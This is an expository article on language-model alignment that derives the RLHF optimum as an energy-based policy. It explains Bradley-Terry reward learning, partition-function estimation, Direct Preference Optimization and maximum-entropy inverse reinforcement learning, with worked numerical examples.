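# Energy-based models of preferred responses: how reward learning relates to imitation in language-model alignment

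## Energy, reward and the distribution of preferred responses

A language model could answer any prompt with many different texts, each with some probability. Training it to give the answers people prefer shifts probability toward those answers. Developers mainly do this in two ways. In imitation, the model learns from examples of good answers and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

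An energy-based model gives every possible outcome a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. When the outcomes are a language model's responses and the scores come from a reward, the distribution makes preferred responses more likely. RLHF aims at exactly this distribution, and we can also fit it to examples of preferred responses by the method that imitation learning uses. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue from this that the reward-learning stage of RLHF is itself a form of imitation (*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*).

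### Policies, preference pairs and the two stages of RLHF

The symbol $x$ stands for a prompt and $y$ for a response, which is a complete string of tokens (words or pieces of words). A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here a whole response counts as one action. The model produces tokens one at a time, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of their probabilities.

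After pretraining on general text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is maximum likelihood. Xiao and colleagues note that this is the same as behaviour cloning, a classical imitation-learning method. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training should keep the model close to it.

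RLHF proper begins with the reward. In the standard pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The pick is the chosen response $y_w$, the other the rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). A reward model $r(x, y)$, often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, has to learn scores from these choices. That takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

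$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses to the prompt and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by $\ln 4$, about 1.39, wins four times in five. Training the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$.

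This formula depends only on differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, mistakenly call the reward "scale-free" for this reason. The scale does affect predictions, since doubling every reward in the last example would change four wins in five to sixteen in seventeen.

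Human preferences do not always fit the Bradley-Terry assumption. Raheja and Pochhi point to annotators whose tastes differ systematically and to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. Disagreement between annotators is also common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A single reward function can only express such a split as a modest gap in reward, and the gap would be the same whether every annotator found the choice close or two camps were each certain of opposite answers.

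In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy trains to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta > 0$ is the price of moving. Because generating text involves discrete choices, developers usually optimise this with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

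Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it trained on, which is a practical reason for the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalty is needed even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search is exhaustive. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward, so repeated requests for a poem would all get the same poem.

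### Energies and their signs

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define an energy-based model by an energy function $E$, which gives each outcome a number. For responses to a prompt it reads

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x, y))}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \exp(-E(x, y)).$$

The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Low energy means high probability, a convention from physics, where systems settle into low-energy states.

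Often a reasonable distribution already exists and the energy only needs to correct it. The residual form multiplies a base distribution $p_0$ by an exponential:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(-\tilde{E}(x, y))}{Z(x)}.$$

This form is more convenient than the plain one but no more general, since $E = \tilde{E} - \log p_0$ gives the same distribution wherever $p_0$ is positive. Korbak and colleagues give the simple example of a chatbot that must never curse. Clean responses have energy zero, and responses with a curse word have infinite energy and therefore probability zero. The clean responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model.

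The energy-based policy is the residual form with the reference policy as its base and the reward in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

The energy here is $-r(x, y)/\beta$, so raising a response's reward is the same as lowering its energy. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, identify reward with negative energy and the reference model with the base measure. A good response has high reward and low energy, and reward appears with a plus sign in the exponent because the minus sign in the energy cancels the one already there.

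The number $\beta$ is also called the temperature, a term from physics. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward moves the policy from the reference policy. The distribution depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. This allows Xiao and colleagues to set $\beta = 1$ while fitting the reward and bring $\beta$ back when they train the final policy.

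Other work uses "energy-based" for different things. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) applies the term to language models that score whole strings and normalise over all of them, whereas ordinary models normalise over the choices for each next token. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) added an energy of this kind to a pretrained language model and trained it by noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns to tell real data from generated samples. Their models predicted text better than locally normalised baselines. These models have the same mathematical form as the energy-based policy, a language model times an exponential, but their energy was trained to reproduce ordinary text, not to reflect which of two answers a person prefers. Energy-based reward models assign energies to the possible reward values of a given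 response.

### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over the distribution on the left. Let $p$ be the data or a target distribution, and $\pi$ the model. The forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, and the reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$.

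Forward KL penalises omissions. If a response occurs in the data and the model gives it almost no probability, the log ratio for that response becomes very large, and at exactly zero it is infinite, a behaviour for which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the terms "mass-covering" and "zero-avoiding". A bound in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) makes it quantitative. Take any set of responses with total probability $a$ in the data and $b$ under the model. Then the forward KL is at least

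$$a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1 - a) \log \frac{1 - a}{1 - b},$$

which goes to infinity as $b$ goes to zero. It goes there slowly, though. With $a = 1/7$, each tenfold cut in $b$ adds only about a third of a unit once $b$ is small. A model can make a fairly common kind of response very rare at a moderate price.

Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it grows when the model produces responses that are improbable under the target. A response that the model never produces contributes nothing.

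Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. What is left is the fine-tuning loss. So when a model trains by maximum likelihood on chosen responses, it is minimising the forward KL from the chosen distribution, the distribution from which the chosen responses in a dataset come.

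Writers often describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the difference with a target that has two peaks and a model that can form only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the model across both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one of them. The results differ because the model cannot represent the target exactly. If it could, both divergences would reach zero when the model matches the target.

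The labels are also a poor guide to how training changes a model that starts with several peaks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than fine-tuning does, although fine-tuning's mode-covering loss might suggest otherwise. Forward KL, used in fine-tuning, can move probability away from an old peak to cover new data, while reverse KL, used in reinforcement learning, can shift one peak towards the target and leave the other where it was.

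### Why the optimum of RLHF is an energy-based policy

Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Take out a factor of $-\beta$, so that both terms sit under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} \right].$$

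Since $r/\beta = \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to one; it sums to $Z$. But by definition it equals $Z\, \pi^*(y)$, where $\pi^*$ is the energy-based policy. Substituting that and pulling out $\log Z$, which is the same for every response, gives

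$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the energy-based policy is the unique optimum, with value $\beta \log Z$. Rafailov and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the last line as an exact identity, which is more useful because it shows how far every policy falls short of the optimum as well as which policy is best.

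The objective includes a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising a different KL divergence, the reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

The result is older than RLHF. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) traces it to relative-entropy policy search and to work that treats reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. It also notes that the optimum has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. Tan and Hong stress that the optimum follows from the objective alone, so it does not depend on the training algorithm. Training may not reach this optimum, however, because the derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution and practical algorithms optimise approximations to $J$. Korbak and colleagues add that a language model with a given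 architecture may be unable to express $\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They take this to mean that RLHF is mainly a way of approximating a distribution, and that reward maximisation is a secondary description of it. They cite Generative Distributional Control, which approaches a target distribution by minimising forward KL. That objective is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet the method gets comparable results. Their reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of distribution from the choice of how to get a model to sample from it.

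### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and their rewards are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0.

At $\beta = 1$ the factors $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying by the reference probability of 1/3 gives weights of 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so $Z = 7/3$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the policy 4/7, 2/7, 1/7. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the factors to 16, 4 and 1, so $Z = 7$ and the policy is 16/21, 4/21, 1/21. The ranking is unchanged, but A's probability rises from 57% to 76% and C's falls from 14% to 5%. The policy approaches always choosing A as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, and returns to the reference as $\beta$ grows.

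The identity from the derivation can be checked by hand on a few policies at $\beta = 1$:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective $J$ | Reverse KL to $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.154 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.288 | 0.560 |
| Never C (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1.155 | 0.462 | 0.693 | 0.154 |
| Energy-based policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 0.990 | 0.143 | 0.847 | 0 |

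The last two columns add up to $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.847$ in every row, up to rounding. "Always A" earns the highest reward but ranks last because the KL penalty cancels most of that reward. "Never C" has a reverse KL to $\pi^*$ of only 0.154, no higher than the untrained policy's. However, the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to "Never C" is infinite, because C has probability 1/7 under $\pi^*$ and zero under "Never C".

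Under Bradley-Terry, the same rewards imply that people prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's probabilities have the same ratios, so A is twice as likely as B. This match depends on $\beta$ being 1 and the reference policy being uniform. A lower temperature makes the policy favor the higher-reward response more strongly than people do. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy produces A four times as often as B, although people still prefer A by only two to one.

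The reference policy matters as much as the reward. In general the odds between two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

A response that the reference policy makes a million times less likely than A needs a reward about $13.8\,\beta$ higher than A's to become equally likely. If its reference probability is zero, no finite reward can raise its probability above zero.

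### From a distribution back to a reward

The formula also runs in the other direction. Taking logarithms of the energy-based policy and solving for the reward, as Rafailov and colleagues do, gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the log-ratio reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio rewards of A, B and C are $\ln(12/7)$, $\ln(6/7)$ and $\ln(3/7)$, each lower than the original reward by $\ln(7/3)$. Subtracting the same amount from every reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, so the two sets of rewards are interchangeable.

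One can therefore start from a distribution and derive the reward that produces it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* does this for a target that is a mixture of two Gaussians, one of which the reference policy underweights. The reward is a correction to the reference policy's log density, positive where the policy assigns too little probability and negative where it assigns too much. With this reward, the optimum of the RLHF objective is exactly the target.

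If the target is the distribution of responses people choose, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and the reference policy gives some probability to every response people choose, then the reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ the optimal policy. Any other reward with the same optimal policy differs from this one only by a constant for each prompt. With the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed, learning what people reward and learning to imitate what they choose are therefore the same problem in different variables. However, fitting the reward to examples by maximum likelihood still requires $Z(x)$, which for real text is a sum over far more strings than any computer could enumerate.

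## The partition function and why it is hard to compute

We can compare two responses to the same prompt without knowing $Z(x)$, but we need it to calculate either response's probability or to recover a reward from a policy.

### What the partition function measures

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the energy-based policy by maximising the RLHF objective under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires every response to have the same value of

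$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

The left side is a response's reward minus its share of the KL penalty. Averaging it over the policy's responses gives the objective $J$, so the best value $J$ can reach on this prompt is again $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, response A has a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.539. Response C has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.847, which is negative because the policy produces C less often than the reference policy does. For both responses, the reward minus the penalty is 0.847, or $\ln(7/3)$.

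The partition function is also an average over the reference policy's responses:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)\big].$$

This puts $\beta \log Z(x)$ between the average reward under the reference policy and the highest reward available. In the example, the average is 0.693 and the highest is 1.386, while $\beta \log Z(x)$ is 0.847 at $\beta = 1$, 0.973 at $\beta = 0.5$, and 1.277 at $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a soft value function of the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given starting point.

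### Why enumeration fails

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) writes out the sum over every sequence of $T$ tokens from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ responses of just five tokens, and a computer that scored a billion per second would take ten million years to score them all.

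An ordinary language model also assigns probabilities to all these strings, but it never has to add them up, because it normalises one token at a time. With 50,000 options for each token, a 100-token response requires only five million terms. The energy-based policy cannot do this, because the reward model scores complete responses. To find the probability of even the first token, we would have to add up the weights of every response that starts with it. Dai and Du note that an intractable partition function makes it difficult to calculate probabilities and to draw samples.

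### Estimating it from samples

A sum with that many terms can still be easy to estimate. A pollster can learn the average opinion of millions of voters from a thousand of them, and $Z(x)$ is an average as well. The plain Monte Carlo estimate draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, scores them and averages their weights:

$$\hat{Z}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(r(x, y_i)/\beta\big), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

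The estimate is unbiased, so its expected value is exactly $Z(x)$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that its accuracy depends only on how the rewards of reference responses are distributed, not on the number of possible strings. Rare responses with high rewards make the estimate less accurate, because the exponential gives a response with a modestly higher reward a very large weight.

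Suppose one response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a weight of 10,000, and every other response has a weight of 1. Then

$$Z = 0.001 \times 10{,}000 + 0.999 \times 1 = 10.999.$$

With 100 samples, these are the possible outcomes:

| Appearances of the rare response | Probability | $\hat{Z}$ | $\log \hat{Z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 101 | 4.6 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 201 or more | 5.3 or more |

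The estimate averages 11 but is never close to 11. About nine times in ten it is exactly 1, and the sample then contains no sign that a response is missing. Yet the energy-based policy would produce the missing response 91% of the time, since that response contributes 10 of the 10.999 units in $Z$. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once, and about 83,000 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of $Z$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 10,000 corresponds to a reward only 0.92 higher than that of the other responses.

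The logarithm has a further problem. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat{Z}(x)\big] \le \log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Z}(x)\big] = \log Z(x),$$

and the estimate of $\log Z$ is too low on average even though the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased. In the example, $\log \hat{Z}$ averages 0.44 while $\log Z$ is 2.40. The bias matters because the formulas that link rewards to policies contain $\log Z$, not $Z$.

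*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bounds this bias. If every weight is at least $a$ and the variance of the weights is $s^2$, then $\log \hat{Z}$ is too low by at most $s^2/(2Na^2)$ on average. More samples therefore shrink the bias, but the bound is only informative when the weights are similar. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the paper's 24 samples per prompt, the bound is at most 0.015 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it can reach 2.5 million, which is uninformative because $\log Z$ cannot exceed 10.

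Matrenok and colleagues calculate a far higher figure than 24. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, they find that a reasonable estimate of $Z$ at $\beta = 0.1$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples. The responses that dominate $Z$ then have rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, and the reference policy would practically never produce one. This calculation assumes that rewards still follow the normal curve that far from the mean, which nobody could check by sampling.

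The gap between 24 and $10^{40}$ has more to do with the rewards than with the method. Cheng and colleagues train on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the checker can read and 0 for an unreadable one. Simplify this to 1 for correct and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of reference responses that are correct. Then

$$Z(x) = 1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta},$$

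so estimating $Z$ amounts to estimating how often the reference policy solves the problem. If it succeeds half the time, 24 samples typically put $\log Z$ within about 0.2 of the truth, even at $\beta = 0.1$. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 24 samples contain no correct answer 79% of the time, and the estimate is then 1 when $Z$ is about 221. Sampling works on problems that the reference policy can already solve fairly often.

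Sampling from a better distribution would help. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) samples responses from the policy being trained and multiplies each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ to correct for not sampling from the reference. If the policy had already reached $\pi^*$, every corrected weight would equal $Z$, so one sample would be enough. Early in training, though, the policy is still close to the reference and misses the same responses.

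### How Direct Preference Optimization avoids it

In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) cite earlier work on control tasks in which approximating the partition function made performance worse. They use a loss in which the partition function cancels, an approach they take from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models.

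The derivation starts from the reward that a given optimal policy implies, which is the log-ratio reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs the difference between the rewards of the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Inserting the formula for each gives

$$\begin{aligned} r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = {} & \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) \\ & - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x). \end{aligned}$$

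Both responses answer the same prompt, so both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the two copies cancel. What remains is a difference of log-ratio rewards. DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it to the labelled choices by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l),$$

where $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the values of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen and the rejected response. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the log-ratio reward in place of a separate reward model. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models, whereas the original formula required a sum over about $10^{470}$ strings. Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log ratios are zero and every pair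 has a loss of $\ln 2$.

Cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi present as the generalisation of Bradley-Terry, builds the probability of a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining responses. Each choice has probability $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, so a term that all the rewards share cancels between the numerator and denominator.

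### What the cancellation costs

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Adding $f(x)$ doesn't change the predicted preference between two responses to the same prompt, so $f(x)$ can't be determined from such comparisons, however many are collected.

The offset does not affect the choice between responses to one prompt, but it is a problem when comparing scores across prompts. Suppose the three responses to one prompt are all excellent, with rewards of $10 + \ln 4$, $10 + \ln 2$ and 10, and the three responses to another are all terrible, with rewards of $-10 + \ln 4$, $-10 + \ln 2$ and $-10$. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, both prompts give log-ratio rewards of 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. A developer who removed responses scoring below 0 from a dataset would keep the best of the terrible ones and throw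 out two excellent ones.

Averaging the log-ratio reward over a policy's own responses doesn't recover the missing information, because the average is $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. A separate reward model's scores look comparable across prompts, but if it was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, any real comparability comes from how the network generalises.

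Matrenok and colleagues also object that relative signals don't distinguish pairs in which both responses are better than what the policy currently produces from pairs in which both are worse. The DPO loss is the same in either case and pushes the two responses apart, although a good rejected response might be worth learning from. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt note that a choice also doesn't indicate how much better the preferred response is. When numerical rewards are available, a regression can fit the difference in log-ratio rewards to the difference in numerical rewards. This uses the size of the difference and still cancels $Z$, but loses the absolute level of the rewards.

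A loss on single responses can use the absolute level, but this requires $Z$. Cheng and colleagues put the estimate $\hat{Z}$ into the formula for the energy-based policy, which gives each response a target probability $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} / \hat{Z}$. Their loss is the squared error $(\log \pi_\theta - \log q)^2$, which is zero when the policy gives the response its target probability. An error in $\hat{Z}$ shifts the target for every response to the prompt. In the case with the rare response, an estimate of 1 instead of 11 sets the target for each common response to its reference probability, which is 11 times the correct target. The targets for all responses then add up to 11, so no policy can meet them all. If the training data also lack the rare response, the loss is already zero at the reference policy, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

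Estimating $Z$ more accurately uses computation that could otherwise go to training. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of reference samples within a budget of 40 generated responses per prompt. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.2% with 8 reference samples, 40.7% with 20, 44.6% with 24 and 42.3% with 32. Each extra reference sample left one fewer policy response for training, and the update schedule also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more accurate estimate of $Z$. Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating $Z$ by replacing each reward with its rank among reference responses, which gives $Z$ a known value.

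### Why the log-ratio reward normalises itself

DPO never computes a partition function, but the log-ratio reward has one, and its value is always 1. Inserting that reward into the definition of $Z$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left( \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1,$$

provided that the reference policy gives some probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce.

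The last step holds because the language model is autoregressive, meaning that it generates each token from the ones before it and normalises at every step. For responses of two tokens, $y = (t_1, t_2)$, the sum is

$$\sum_{t_1} \pi_\theta(t_1 \mid x) \sum_{t_2} \pi_\theta(t_2 \mid x, t_1).$$

The inner sum is 1 for every first token, so the total reduces to the sum over first tokens, which is also 1. The same argument applies to longer responses as long as generation is certain to end, which a length limit guarantees. The total is 1 for every setting of the parameters, regardless of how well the model is trained.

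Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that the log-ratio form can express any preferences that another reward could. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function gives an equivalent one whose partition function is 1, and each set of equivalent rewards contains only one such function. DPO always uses this function, which fixes the unknown offset. The choice is a convention, so it adds no information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

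Normalisation restricts how the scores can change during training. A separate reward model can raise the scores of all responses at once, but a policy can make one response more probable only by making others less probable. Normalisation also caps each response's score, because no probability can exceed 1. For example, a response with a reference probability of 0.2 can never have a log-ratio reward above $\beta \ln 5$.

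The value of 1 depends on dividing the reward by the same $\beta$ that multiplies the log ratio. The Bradley-Terry model exponentiates the reward without this division. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, the exponentials of the undivided log-ratio rewards average 0.88 under the reference policy. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a probability model from these undivided exponentials. The model's normalising sum changes as the policy trains, and the paper treats rejected responses as samples for estimating it.

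## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Fitting a reward to examples by maximum likelihood with gradient ascent requires the derivative of $\log Z(x)$, but not the value of $Z(x)$. This derivative is an average over responses, so it can be estimated from samples. Researchers in route planning and robotics learned rewards from expert behaviour this way long before the method was applied to language models.

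### The two terms of the gradient

Let $p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of an expert's responses. We model the expert as an energy-based policy $\pi_\phi$ whose reward $r_\phi$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$. The log-probability of a response is then

$$\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x).$$

The reference policy does not depend on $\phi$. Differentiating $\log Z_\phi$ gives

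$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r_\phi(x, y)/\beta)}{Z_\phi(x)} \cdot \frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big],$$

because the fraction in the sum is the model's own probability for $y$. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big] \Big).$$

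The first term raises the reward of demonstrated responses, and the second lowers the reward of responses that the model produces. Training stops when the two averages match.

In the example with responses A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, an expert might produce the responses with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If each response has its own reward, starting at zero, the model initially produces each one a third of the time. The first gradient is therefore 0.24 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.19 for C. B's reward falls at first because the model produces B slightly more often than the expert does. It recovers as A's rising reward reduces B's probability. Training ends with rewards of $\ln 2$, 0 and $-\ln 2$, which give the same policy as the rewards in the original example because each is lower by $\ln 2$.

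Here every response has its own parameter, so the model can match the expert exactly. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of a few features, $r_\phi = \phi^\top f(x, y)$, then $\nabla_\phi r_\phi = f$ and training stops once the model's average features match the expert's. A reward with length as its only feature would stop improving once the model's responses were as long as the expert's on average, regardless of their content.

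Many distributions share the same average features, and Dai and Du derive which of them this method selects. They maximise entropy while holding the feature averages fixed, using a Lagrange multiplier for each feature. This gives a distribution proportional to $\exp(\phi^\top f)$, and the multipliers are the reward weights. If a reference policy replaces the uniform base, the same calculation selects, from the distributions with those feature averages, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

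### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The problem is ambiguous if we assume that the expert always acts optimally, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. It may also have no useful solution, because real experts make mistakes and no single reward may make everything they did the best choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both difficulties by treating the expert as a sampler from an energy-based model. A trajectory $\zeta$, such as a driver's route, has features $f_\zeta$ and probability

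$$P(\zeta \mid \phi) = \frac{\exp(\phi^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\phi)}.$$

This is the energy-based policy with a uniform reference over trajectories and $\beta = 1$, in a deterministic environment. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and those with lower rewards are exponentially less likely but still possible. A reward of zero is no longer consistent with all behavior, because it implies that the driver picks routes at random.

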